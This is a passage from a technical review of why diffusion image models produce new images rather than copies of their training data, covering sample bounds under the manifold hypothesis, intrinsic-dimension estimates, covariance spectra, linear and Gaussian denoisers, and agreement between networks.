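Large image models show a milder form of overfitting without copying. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Diffusion Models Generalize but Not in the Way You Might Think*, found that with long training on ImageNet, the denoising error on new images eventually rises at intermediate noise while the error on training images keeps falling. They then had the network predict clean images from points the sampler had reached at the same noise levels, instead of from noisy photographs. As a set, the predictions were about equally close to the training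 images and the held-out ones. They conclude that the sampler rarely reaches the regions where the network has overfitted, though they do not know why. This resembles the middle phase of the kernel theory.

This evidence is weaker when the inputs come from the sampler, however, because the same predictions are then compared with two similar sets of photographs. By the triangle inequality, the two distances would be close even if the model were copying. Direct counts of copies are more convincing. Bonnaire and colleagues found no copies for some time after the losses had separated, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues found very few even as their networks' outputs came to depend on the training set.

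### The same training on a random list

None of these explanations for the delay requires the data to have any structure, and we can use this fact to test how much they explain. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on strings of eight symbols from an alphabet of 16. The strings followed an artificial grammar that allows 262,144 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible strings. With $n = 256$, the model produced valid strings only when it copied them. With $n = 16{,}384$, more than 85% of its outputs were valid before copying began, and they included strings not in the training set.

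Suppose we replace the grammar with a list of 262,144 random strings and train the same network on 16,384 of them. Copying should begin at about the same time as before, because the delay depends on the number of samples and not on any rule behind them. If we stop training earlier, the outputs will be new. But the network can have learned little more than that all symbols are about equally common, so only about one output in 16,000 will be on the list.

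With longer training, the model would output valid strings, but only by copying its training strings. This would bring it closer to the true distribution, since the total variation distance is 0.94 for a model that copies all its training strings equally often and above 0.9999 for one that outputs random strings. No method could do much better, because the 16,384 training strings give no information about the other 245,760. In the grammar, the training strings do give information about the others, because every string is produced by seven rules from the same set of 192.

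## Data near a low-dimensional set

In the artificial grammar, a small set of rules connects the strings a model has seen to those it has not. For photographs, the most popular candidate for such a connection is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that data with $d$ coordinates lie on or near a set of much lower dimension $k$, the intrinsic dimension. If so, about $h^{-k}$ cells of width $h$ cover the data instead of $h^{-d}$, and the number of samples needed should fall accordingly.

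Two numbers, the dot's coordinates, determine an 80 by 80 pixel image of one white dot on a black background, so $k = 2$. But images with the dot on different pixels are perpendicular as vectors, so the smallest linear subspace that contains them all has 6400 dimensions. The images lie on a two-dimensional surface that curves through the entire space.

Theorems about data near a low-dimensional set make different assumptions about the set's shape. The simplest is a linear subspace, where every data point is $x = Ua$ for a vector $a$ of $k$ coefficients and a matrix $U$ with orthonormal columns. A curved manifold is approximately flat only at small scales. How small depends on its reach, the largest distance such that every point within that distance of the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A sphere's reach is its radius. The set can also be a union of subspaces or manifolds, in which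 different classes, such as dogs and cars, can lie on different components.

Real photographs are at best close to a low-dimensional set, because camera noise disturbs every pixel and gives the data the full dimension $d$. The data look $k$-dimensional only at scales well above the noise, so any measured value of $k$ depends on the scale at which it was measured.

### Why the score points towards the set

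Suppose the data lie on a linear subspace. Split a noisy point $y$ into a part $y_\parallel$ inside the subspace and a part $y_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is pure noise, so the score has two separate terms:

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = -\frac{y_\perp}{\sigma^2} + \nabla \log q_\sigma(y_\parallel),$$

where $q_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy data within the subspace. The first term points straight back to the subspace and has length of about $\sqrt{d-k}/\sigma$, which grows without limit as the noise falls. If the density is smooth, the second term stays bounded. For $d = 3072$, $k = 30$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and normally distributed coefficients with variance 1, the lengths are about 5,500 and 5.5.

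At low noise, nearly all of the possible reduction in training loss comes from finding the subspace. With the same numbers, a denoiser that returns its input unchanged has a squared error of $d\sigma^2 \approx 0.31$. Projecting the input onto the subspace reduces the error to $k\sigma^2 = 0.003$. Also knowing the density within the subspace reduces the error by only another $k\sigma^4$, or 0.0000003.

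Curved manifolds behave much like flat ones. In *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions*, Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis (2024) prove that high-dimensional noise is almost perpendicular to all lines between two points of the manifold simultaneously, with a cosine of at most about $\sqrt{k/d}$. The noise therefore nearly cancels out of the denoiser's weights, and the only points of the manifold that keep any weight are within about $\sigma\sqrt{k}$ of the true image, up to logarithmic factors. So the ideal denoiser recovers the clean image with an error that depends on $k$ and not on $d$.

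### Sample bounds in terms of $k$

The first bound of this kind for smooth densities comes from Oko and colleagues. They assume that the data lie exactly on an unknown $k$-dimensional subspace, and that the density within it meets the same conditions as in their result for the full space. The expected Wasserstein error is then at most of order

$$n^{-(s+1-\delta)/(k+2s)}$$

for any fixed $\delta > 0$. This is essentially their earlier rate with $k$ in place of $d$.

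Azangulov and colleagues extend the rate to curved manifolds. Their manifold is compact, has a reach bounded away from zero, and is somewhat smoother than the density on it. Earlier work had achieved the optimal power of $n$ for manifolds, but with an extra factor of $d^{\,s+k/2}$ in the error, which is about $10^{59}$ for $d = 3072$, $k = 30$ and $s = 2$. The new bound depends on the ambient dimension only through logarithms.

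An unusual network removes the factor. It uses some training points as anchors and, for each anchor, computes the subspace spanned by the directions to nearby anchors. Each subspace has only about $\log n$ dimensions. Small networks work inside these subspaces, and a weighted average combines their outputs. The subspaces are computed directly from the data, not trained. If a single ordinary network has to learn them, the bound on the squared score error grows by a factor of $d$.

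Boffi, Jacot and colleagues (2024) prove in *Shallow diffusion networks provably learn hidden low-dimensional structure* that networks without such a design can also adapt to a subspace. Their proof covers networks with one very wide hidden layer and a limit on the size of the weights, and assumes that the score within the subspace is Lipschitz. These networks need about $\varepsilon^{-(k+5)}$ samples, times a polynomial in $d$, to bring the KL divergence down to $\varepsilon^2$ slightly before the noise reaches zero. The network needs no information about the subspace, although the weight limit in the theorem depends on $k$. Finding the best such network is computationally intractable in the worst case.

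All these bounds assume some smoothness. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, 2026) drops both this assumption and the manifold assumption, and requires only that the data have a finite moment of order above 2. It measures dimension by a version of the Wasserstein dimension, $d^*$, which is based on the number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to cover all of the probability except a share that shrinks with $\varepsilon$. This number grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-d^*}$. For data spread evenly over a $k$-dimensional manifold with $k > 2$, $d^*$ equals $k$, and it is also defined for fractals and other irregular sets. The Wasserstein error of the diffusion model is then at most about $n^{-1/d^*}$.

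A model that copies its training data would also satisfy this bound, because the distribution that puts equal weight on each of the $n$ training points has an error of the same order. In fact, the proof relies on networks that closely approximate the empirical score, with a number of weights exponential in $d$. The theorem therefore shows that low dimension helps with fidelity, but it gives no reason to expect novel samples.

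Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the effect of dimension on images. They took an image generator with 128 input numbers, set all but 10 or 100 of them to zero, and produced 11,000 pictures each of dogs, soap bubbles and goldfish. They then trained U-Nets on 1,000 to 10,000 of these pictures, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. The FID was consistently lower for the data with 10 free inputs. This fits the theory, but pictures with fewer free inputs are also less varied, and FID does not detect copying.

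Could a better method remove the exponential dependence on $k$? In *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026) show that it could not. They consider data in a bounded part of an unknown $k$-dimensional subspace, with $k \geq 2$ and no smoothness assumed. At a small noise level $\sigma$, the best achievable KL divergence between the noisy data distribution and an estimate of it is of order

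$$\frac{\sigma^{-k}}{n},$$

with constants that depend on $k$ and the size of the region but not on $d$. This has the same form as the rate for discrete data, where the number of possible sequences took the place of $\sigma^{-k}$. Here the subspace contains about $\sigma^{-k}$ cells that the noise does not blur together, and without smoothness each cell needs its own samples. Smoothness lowers the exponent, but the bump construction works inside a subspace too, so for any fixed $s$ the requirement is still exponential in $k$.

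### When a linear number of samples is enough

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a diffusion model can learn a mixture of low-rank Gaussians from a number of samples merely proportional to $k$. In the version the paper analyses, each data point belongs to one of several $k$-dimensional subspaces, all equally likely and perpendicular to each other. Its coefficients within that subspace are independent standard normal numbers.

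With a single subspace, the proof takes a few lines. The correct denoiser is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\, UU^\top y,$$

which projects $y$ onto the subspace and then shrinks it, just as $y/(1+\sigma^2)$ did for normal data on a line. Wang and colleagues give their network exactly this form and let training choose only $U$. Write $c = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$. Averaged over the noise, the loss on a training point $x_i$ is

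$$\|x_i\|^2 - c(2-c)\,\|U^\top x_i\|^2 + c^2\sigma^2 k.$$

Only the middle term depends on $U$, and $c(2-c)$ is positive. Minimising the loss therefore means choosing the subspace that captures the most of the training points' squared length, which is principal component analysis. If the data contain no noise, $k$ samples in general position span the subspace, and the network recovers it exactly.

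With several subspaces, training must also group the points by subspace. The network assigns each training point to the subspace on which its projection is longest, and minimising the loss is equivalent to subspace clustering, the standard problem of sorting points into unknown subspaces. The minimum of the loss recovers every subspace if each one has at least $k$ samples, with an error proportional to the noise in the data. If a subspace has fewer, some minimisers recover it incorrectly. The theorem requires the data to lie very close to the subspaces. For $k = 30$ and $n = 10^5$, the allowed noise is about 0.3% of the length of a typical data point.

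Assuming that the coefficients are normally distributed reduces the required number of samples from exponential to linear in the subspace dimension $k$. This assumption fixes the density within each subspace, so the samples only have to determine the subspaces. Describing a $k$-dimensional subspace takes $k(d-k)$ numbers, and $k$ samples provide $kd$. If the coefficients could follow any density with two derivatives, the requirement would again be exponential in $k$, even if the subspace were known.

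The network is also a special case, because it has the right formula built in and can't represent the exact minimiser $\hat f$. The theorem therefore does not explain why a flexible network avoids copying, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. During training, the network also uses the clean point to select the subspace, and that point is not available when the model generates images.

Experiments with this network in $d = 48$ dimensions agreed with the theorem. For subspaces of dimension 2 to 8, recovery went from failure to success as the number of samples rose. With two subspaces, the team started gradient descent from the output of a clustering method to aid recovery. An ordinary U-Net trained on the same kind of data needed far more samples, about 50 per intrinsic dimension, before 95% of its outputs counted as new.

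The team repeated the test with four sets of photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. When they plotted the share of new images against $n/k$, with $k$ estimated from trained models, the curves for all four sets nearly coincided. The share reached 95% at about 630 images per dimension, or 6,800 images for CIFAR-10. Plotting against $n/k^2$ gave a worse match.

This is modest evidence for a linear law. The estimated dimensions ranged only from 10.8 to 16.7, and the test measured novelty rather than closeness to the true distribution. Every network trained for the same 100,000 steps. Because the training time before copying begins is proportional to $n$, longer training would probably have raised the threshold of 630.

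### How many dimensions images have

That experiment estimated $k$ from the denoiser. For the ideal denoiser, the matrix of derivatives with respect to the noisy image is the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by $\sigma^2$. When the data lie on a $k$-dimensional subspace, this matrix has rank $k$. Wang and colleagues counted how many of its largest singular values account for 98% of the sum of squares, and averaged the count over 15 sampling runs.

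| Dataset, at $d = 3072$ | Estimated $k$ |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 11.5 |
| FFHQ (portraits from Flickr) | 15.8 |
| AFHQ (animal faces) | 16.7 |

In a separate test, moving a noisy portrait along the leading directions changed the sitter's apparent gender, hairstyle or colouring, while moving it in a random direction changed almost nothing.

But the count depends on the noise level, and the team used the level that gave the lowest count. That level is fairly high, so variations smaller than the noise barely affect the count. Older estimates are larger. In 2021, Phillip Pope and colleagues used distances between neighbouring images to estimate the dimension of ImageNet at between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they included.

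Flat approximations need many more directions. Wang and colleagues fitted a Gaussian with 200 directions to each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Images generated from the resulting mixture had the same overall layout as those a U-Net generated from the same starting noise, but lacked fine detail. Their average distance from the U-Net's images was 31.3, only slightly better than the 33.6 for a single Gaussian fitted to the whole dataset.

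Suppose $k = 30$, near the lower end of the ImageNet estimates, and the data set is scaled to have a diameter of about 1. The next table gives the number of samples required for an error of 0.1 under each set of assumptions, ignoring constants.

| Assumption about the data within the set | Measure of error | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz score, shallow network | square root of KL divergence | $10^{35}$, times a polynomial in $d$ |
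| No smoothness | Wasserstein | $10^{30}$ |
| Smoothness 2 | total variation, with the set known | $10^{17}$ |
| Smoothness 2 | Wasserstein | $2 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Standard normal on a linear subspace | error in the subspace | 30 |

The bound for arbitrary densities on 6400 pixels is $10^{3202}$ samples. Assuming that the data lie near a low-dimensional set lowers it to about $10^{11}$, even in the most favourable case that does not fix the density in advance. That is still a million times more than the 100,000 faces in the dataset.

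With the lowest estimates of $k$, the required number of samples is closer to the size of real datasets. For $k = 10.8$ and $s = 2$, the Wasserstein rate requires about 86,000 samples, not far above the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. However, this allows an error of a tenth of the distance between the two most different images, which is very crude. Reducing the error to a hundredth of that distance would take about seven billion samples.

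A single value of $k$ may also be the wrong way to describe the data. In 2025, Florentin Guth, Zahra Kadkhodaie and Eero Simoncelli trained a network to estimate the probability of ImageNet images and found that the dimension of an image's neighbourhood varies substantially with the image's content. They regard this as evidence against the usual picture of one low-dimensional manifold. A union of manifolds with different dimensions could fit this finding, but the highest-dimensional manifolds would then largely determine how many samples are needed, and an average $k$ would understate that number.

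### Finding the set without learning the density

Defenders of the manifold hypothesis can reply that the table covers the wrong task. A model that has learned the set but not the density on it would produce realistic new images in the wrong proportions, and people judging images by eye would rarely notice. Models could well learn the set first, because the part of the score that points towards it is much larger than the part that runs along it.

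*When Scores Learn Geometry* (Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that, as $\sigma$ falls, the sampler's outputs still concentrate on the set if the score error is small compared with $1/\sigma^2$. Getting the distribution on the set right requires the error itself to go to zero. Shen and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Manifold Generalization Provably Precedes Memorization*, arguing that a coarse score can already yield new samples near the manifold.

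For a linear subspace, finding the set is cheap even in the worst case. Luo and colleagues take data within a distance $R$ of the origin and consider the subspace spanned by the first $m$ samples. They prove that the expected squared distance of a new point from this subspace is at most

$$\frac{kR^2}{m+k}.$$

A sample outside the current span adds a new direction to it, which can happen at most $k$ times. If new points often fall far outside the span, the next sample is likely to add a missing direction. For $k = 30$, about 3,000 samples reduce the expected squared distance from a new point to the span to 1% of $R^2$, whatever the density and the ambient dimension. Learning the density to a comparable accuracy takes $\sigma^{-k}$ samples.

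Curvature makes the set harder to find. According to Azangulov and colleagues, the best possible error for a manifold with $\beta$ derivatives is about $n^{-\beta/k}$. With $k = 30$ and $\beta = 3$, an error of 0.1 requires $10^{10}$ samples, only about twenty times fewer than the Wasserstein rate requires for the density. With $\beta = 15$, it requires about 100, again ignoring constants. The reply therefore works well for sets that are flat or very smooth, but nobody has established that photographs form such a set. The sheet of white dots, for example, bends sharply whenever the dot moves by one pixel.

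The face experiment also suggests that networks learn more than where the set lies. Two networks given the same starting noise produced nearly the same face, whereas networks that had learned only where faces lie could have produced different realistic ones. The part of the score that runs along the set must therefore also have been similar in both networks, though a shared bias could explain this similarity too.

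Some bias is necessary in any case, because the training images are themselves a low-dimensional set of $n$ isolated points, with dimension zero. A network that learns this set reproduces its training data. Only a bias toward smoother, more extended sets would lead it to the surface that the points came from. The biases of real networks do not suit every low-dimensional set. On images of plain disks, which vary in only five ways, the networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed noise clearly less well than the best possible denoiser.

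## Data whose variance is concentrated in few directions

The intrinsic dimension of photographs is hard to measure, but their covariance is easy to compute from a dataset. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the images vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on through all $d$ directions. The variances along these directions, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and are together called the covariance spectrum.

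For images, the spectrum falls roughly as a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. The leading directions are broad patterns, such as the brightness of the background or the placement of shadows, and the later ones add detail. In 6400 dimensions, the first 30 directions would hold 43% of the variance for $\alpha = 1$ and 98% for $\alpha = 2$.

A steep spectrum does not imply a low intrinsic dimension, or vice versa. For $\alpha = 2$, the last of the 6400 directions has about 41 million times less variance than the first, but its variance is still nonzero, so normally distributed data with this spectrum have intrinsic dimension 6400. The images of a single white dot have intrinsic dimension 2, but if the dot is equally likely to be on any pixel, their spectrum is flat, with the same variance in every direction except overall brightness, which never changes.

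### A diffusion model that can only generate Gaussians

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, ask how the spectrum affects the number of samples a diffusion model needs. To get exact answers, they replace the network with a linear function of the noisy image, plus a constant, at each noise level. The training loss then depends on the data only through the sample mean $\hat\mu$ and the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$, and the best such denoiser is

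$$f(y) = \hat\mu + \hat\Sigma\,(\hat\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y - \hat\mu).$$

For noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the optimal linear denoiser fitted to the training data multiplies the deviation from the mean by $\hat\lambda/(\hat\lambda+\sigma^2)$ along a principal direction with sample variance $\hat\lambda$. It therefore leaves the deviation almost unchanged in directions where the data vary much more than the noise, and shrinks it almost to zero where they vary much less.

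A sampler with this denoiser can only stretch, rotate and shift its starting noise, so it generates a Gaussian distribution $g$ with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma + cI$. The small constant $c$ comes from the finite number of sampler steps or from a penalty on large weights during training.

Merger and Goldt also assume that the data distribution $p$ is itself Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The KL divergence then has a closed form:

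$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,p) = \frac12\left[\ln\frac{|\Sigma|}{|\hat\Sigma + cI|} + (\mu-\hat\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-\hat\mu) + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\Sigma+cI) - d\right].$$

It averages over generated images, whereas the guarantee for the stochastic sampler averages over real ones. Merger and Goldt find its typical value by averaging over random training sets with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Their formula agrees closely with simulations, and its behaviour changes at $n = d$.

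### More samples than dimensions

When $n$ exceeds $d$ and $c$ is negligible, the formula reduces, apart from a small term for the mean, to

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,p) \approx \frac12\left[1 + \left(\frac nd - 1\right)\ln\!\left(1-\frac dn\right)\right] \approx \frac{d}{4n},$$

where the last step holds for $n$ much larger than $d$. The spectrum has dropped out. To see why, rescale every principal direction so that its variance is 1. This turns any Gaussian into the standard normal distribution, and KL divergence does not change when both distributions undergo the same invertible rescaling. A steep spectrum is therefore exactly as easy to learn as a flat one.

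Counting the unknowns gives the same rate. A covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, or about $d^2/2$, and estimating each one from $n$ samples adds about $1/(2n)$ to the expected divergence. The total is about $d^2/(4n)$, or $d/(4n)$ per dimension.

A small divergence per dimension can add up to a large total. For $d = 6400$ and $n = 10^5$, the divergence is 0.016 per dimension but about 102 nats in total (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The model fits each pixel well, with a typical error of less than half a percent in the pixel's variance. But someone who knew both densities could tell from a single image whether it came from the model. The log ratio of the model's density to the true density would be around +100 for a generated image and −100 for a real one, with a standard deviation of about 14. The total variation distance is therefore almost 1.

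Reducing that distance to 0.1 would take about 320 million samples. That is 3,200 times as many as when only the mean is unknown, but far fewer than $10^{3202}$.

### Fewer samples than dimensions

With $n$ below $d$, the model gives variance $c$ to every direction in which the training images do not vary. If the true variance along one of them is $\lambda$, that direction adds

$$\frac12\left[\ln\frac{\lambda}{c} + \frac{c}{\lambda} - 1\right]$$

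to the divergence. For $c = 10^{-4}$ this is 4.1 nats if $\lambda = 1$ and 1.8 nats if $\lambda = 0.01$. Missing a direction is less serious if the data barely vary along it, which is why a steep spectrum helps here. (In the other order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,g)$, the same two directions would add about 5,000 and 47 nats, so Merger and Goldt have chosen the more forgiving version.)

A steep spectrum also makes the leading directions easier to estimate. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, show that a linear denoiser trained on $n$ samples behaves, on average over training sets, like the correct denoiser for a higher noise variance $\kappa$, which solves

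$$\kappa = \sigma^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}.$$

With 50 samples in 100 dimensions and an average variance of 1 per direction, $\kappa$ tends to 1 for a flat spectrum as the real noise goes to zero. The denoiser then keeps on average only half of the variation in each direction, when it should keep all of it. For $\alpha = 2$, $\kappa$ tends to about 0.03, and the denoiser keeps 95% of the variation along the tenth direction. It still shrinks variation towards the mean along directions whose variance is well below $\kappa$.

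The next table gives the KL divergence per dimension from Merger and Goldt's formula for the same 100-dimensional data, with $c = 10^{-4}$.

| Spectrum | $n = 50$ | $n = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ($\alpha = 0$) | 2.2 | 0.026 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 2.0 | 0.026 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 1.3 | 0.026 |

A larger $c$ also reduces the error when samples are scarce, because it gives the missing directions some variance. If $c$ is too large, it hides real differences between the weak directions. Merger and Goldt find that the best $c$ falls as $n$ grows and as the spectrum gets steeper.

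### Where the exponential went

These results do not require exponentially many samples, even for a flat spectrum, because they assume Gaussian data. A Gaussian in 6400 dimensions has about 20 million parameters to estimate. The power law reduces the error only when $n$ is below $d$, and Merger and Goldt remark that a steep spectrum has no significant effect on where the two regimes meet.

On non-Gaussian data, the linear model converges just as quickly, but to the wrong distribution. If it were trained on samples from one of the bump densities in the minimax lower bound, it would soon converge to a Gaussian without any of the bumps. If it were trained on images of the white dot, it would generate something close to pure noise.

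The spectrum would matter more if we measured error by how far probability mass has to move instead of by KL divergence. For $\alpha = 2$, a model that reproduced the first 30 directions exactly and ignored the rest would miss only 2% of the variance, but its KL divergence would be infinite.

### Which directions training learns first

Training does not fit all directions at the same speed. Suppose that the data have mean zero and that the linear model predicts the noise $z$ instead of the clean image, as many diffusion models do. Along a direction with sample variance $\hat\lambda$, the model multiplies $y$ by a weight $w$, and the loss is

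$$\mathbb{E}(wy - z)^2 = (\hat\lambda + \sigma^2)\,w^2 - 2\sigma w + 1.$$

Gradient descent in small steps from $w = 0$ gives

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\sigma}{\hat\lambda + \sigma^2}\left(1 - e^{-2(\hat\lambda+\sigma^2)\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the training time multiplied by the learning rate. The weight approaches its final value at a rate proportional to $\hat\lambda + \sigma^2$, so directions with high variance come first. At high noise $\sigma^2$ dominates the sum and all directions take about equally long.

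This explains why early stopping helps when $n$ is below $d$. The model learns slowest along the directions missing from the sample, where $\hat\lambda = 0$. At the start, it predicts no noise and returns its input unchanged. It learns to remove all variation along the missing directions only after long training, and this is the mistake that makes the KL divergence so large.

However, no stopping time lets the model fit the weak directions properly without also learning the missing ones. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the model learns a direction of variance 1 about 100 times as fast as a missing one, but a direction of variance 0.01 only twice as fast. Merger and Goldt find that the best stopping time is later for larger datasets and steeper spectra, and that the test loss rises more gradually after it when the spectrum is steeper.

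Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, combine the equations for training with those for sampling. They find that the training time needed for generated images to have the right variance along a direction is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along that direction. A direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. They suggest that this is why generated images often have the right overall shape but wrong details, such as finger joints or the strokes of letters.

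In the experiments, fully connected networks followed this law, but convolutional U-Nets learned many directions almost at once. Most of the image models discussed so far are convolutional, so the linear theory poorly predicts how long they take to learn each direction.

### Comparing linear models with U-Nets

Merger and Goldt trained linear models and U-Nets on CelebA, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For both kinds of model, the test loss barely improved once $n$ was comparable to $d$, though the U-Nets reached a lower loss on large datasets. In the linear model, the KL divergence keeps falling as $d/(4n)$ long after the test loss has flattened, so a flat test loss does not mean that learning is complete.

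They therefore also measured how far each denoiser was from a reference model of the same type, trained on the largest available dataset. On CelebA and CIFAR-10, this distance fell substantially when $n$ was of order $d$, for both U-Nets and linear models. Copying by the U-Nets also faded around $n = d$. Before checking for copies, they removed the five leading principal directions from the images, because two quite different pictures can have a cosine similarity of 0.9 just from sharing a uniformly dark or light background.

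The match between U-Nets and linear models, which both need about $d$ samples, may be partly a coincidence. The experiments on training dynamics showed that the dataset size at which copying stops also depends on network size and training time. The hydrogen-map models also did well on their physical test with $n$ at only a quarter of $d$, which we would not expect from the linear theory.

As the training set grew, the U-Net became more similar to the best linear denoiser in most directions and at most noise levels, but less similar along the leading directions at low noise. Merger and Goldt expect the data's departure from a Gaussian to matter most there, so the U-Net is probably using the extra data to learn what a linear denoiser can't represent.

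### How Gaussian a trained denoiser is

Li, Dai and Qu (2024), in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, fitted the closest linear function to a trained denoiser at each of ten noise levels. Their main examples use the 70,000 portraits of FFHQ. At every level, this function nearly matched the Gaussian denoiser computed from the mean and covariance of the training images. They conclude that diffusion models which generalise have an inductive bias towards the Gaussian structure of their data.

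This result is weaker evidence of a bias than it seems, because any accurate denoiser would pass this test, however far from Gaussian the data are. The linear function closest to the ideal denoiser is the linear denoiser with the lowest error, and that linear denoiser depends only on the data's mean and covariance.

How far the trained denoiser is from the Gaussian one is a separate matter, and here the noise level is decisive.

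| Noise level $\sigma$ | Gap between trained and Gaussian denoiser | What else explains a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80 | below 0.05 per pixel | the exact minimiser is about as close |
| 0.1 to 20 | clearly larger | – |
| 0.002 to 0.1 | below 0.05 per pixel | the right answer is almost the input itself |

Most of the recognisable content of an image forms at middle noise levels. The trained denoiser is strongly nonlinear there, but the Gaussian denoiser was still much closer to it than the exact minimiser was. From the same starting noise, the Gaussian denoiser generated images with the same overall structure as the real model's, and some of the same detail. Li and colleagues also found that very large networks resemble the Gaussian denoiser early in training, before they memorise their data. This is better evidence of a bias towards the Gaussian denoiser, since the loss alone favours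 the exact minimiser.

In *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, Wang and Vastola (2025) apply this approximation by replacing the first 20–30% of sampling steps with the exact solution for a Gaussian, and report no loss of quality. The remaining steps turn the blurred Gaussian estimate into an image.

### Agreement between networks, revisited

If two large sets of faces have nearly the same mean and covariance, Gaussian models fitted to each will turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image. This could explain part of the agreement that Kadkhodaie and colleagues observed between networks trained on different faces.

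Wang and colleagues tested the idea with two disjoint sets of 30,000 portraits from FFHQ, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each set. All four networks gave similar outputs from the same noise, and these outputs resembled the Gaussian prediction. When the team divided the data so that the two sets differed in mean or variance along a principal direction, the networks agreed much less. Strong agreement therefore seems to require shared Gaussian statistics.

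The Gaussian prediction and the linear theory give only a partial explanation. Images closer to the Gaussian prediction were only slightly more consistent across the two sets, with a correlation of 0.24. For portraits of 64 by 64 pixels, the linear theory predicted which starting noises would give the largest disagreements with a rank correlation of 0.33. The disagreements were also much larger than it predicted.

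The theory was more accurate about the effect of limited data. U-Nets trained on 3,000 portraits no longer copied their training images, but the faces they generated had smooth textures and looked too much like the average face, because they varied too little along the lower-variance directions. This deficit had disappeared by about 30,000 portraits.

Agreement can also hide a failure to learn the most important feature of the data. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, consider Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is $1 + \beta$. Two linear models agree more and more as $n$ passes $d$, and their agreement bounds the KL divergence per dimension from both sides. But the special direction is only one of $d$, so it hardly affects either quantity. The leading principal direction of the sample starts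 to align with it only when

$$\frac nd > \frac{1}{\beta^2}.$$

For $\beta = 0.5$, this requires more than $4d$ samples. Just below that number, the two models' outputs already have a cosine similarity of about 0.94, although neither has found the one direction that distinguishes the data from noise.

### Beyond the covariance

A real image model eventually learns more than a Gaussian, unlike the lazy networks that Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analysed. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and tested it on unseen photographs and on random draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the U-Net removed noise equally well from both, so it had not yet used anything beyond the covariance. After that it did better on the photographs.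 The Gaussian stage is short compared with the roughly 100,000 steps over which image quality kept improving in the experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues.

The speed of this change is puzzling. Bardone and colleagues analysed a denoiser with a single hidden unit, which sees each sample only once, on data with two special directions. The data have extra variance along the first. They cluster around two values along the second, but with the same variance as in the remaining directions, so the covariance can't be used to find it. The denoiser needs only slightly more than $d$ samples to find the first direction, but at least about $d^3$ to find the second, or $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ for $d = 6400$.

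Results on related problems suggest that a better algorithm could need only about $d^2$ samples, but Bardone and colleagues say that even this would not fully explain how quickly the U-Net moves beyond the Gaussian stage. They prove that the second, hidden direction becomes nearly as easy to learn as the first if a sample's positions along the two are correlated and training starts with the right signs. The direction with extra variance then helps the denoiser find the hidden one. Photographs may contain many such correlations, but nobody has measured whether they are strong enough to have this effect.

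Maillard and Goldt show that the covariance spectrum of face images does not capture their contours. They decomposed CelebA images into waves and shifted each wave by a random amount, which scrambles the contours but preserves the strength of every wave and the power law in the spectrum. Linear models trained on separate sets of these scrambled faces agreed with each other as closely as those trained on separate sets of real faces.

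## Images made of smooth regions and contours

The contours that the spectrum doesn't capture are often smooth curves. Brightness changes gradually in the areas between them, which make up most of a photograph. Such an image can be described concisely with building blocks that follow its edges.

This property is called sparsity. An image $x$ can be written as a weighted sum of the vectors in any orthonormal basis, which is a set of $d$ perpendicular unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_d$. The weights, $c_j = \langle x, e_j\rangle$, are the coefficients of $x$. The image is sparse in that basis if a few coefficients account for nearly all of its squared length. Images of a single white dot are perfectly sparse in the basis of individual pixels, with one nonzero coefficient each, although their covariance spectrum is flat. Photographs need a basis that changes from image to image, because their edges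 lie in different places.

### How sparsity lowers the denoising error

Suppose that a denoiser multiplies each noisy coefficient by a factor $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 1. The expected squared error in that coefficient is

$$(1-\lambda_j)^2 c_j^2 + \lambda_j^2\sigma^2,$$

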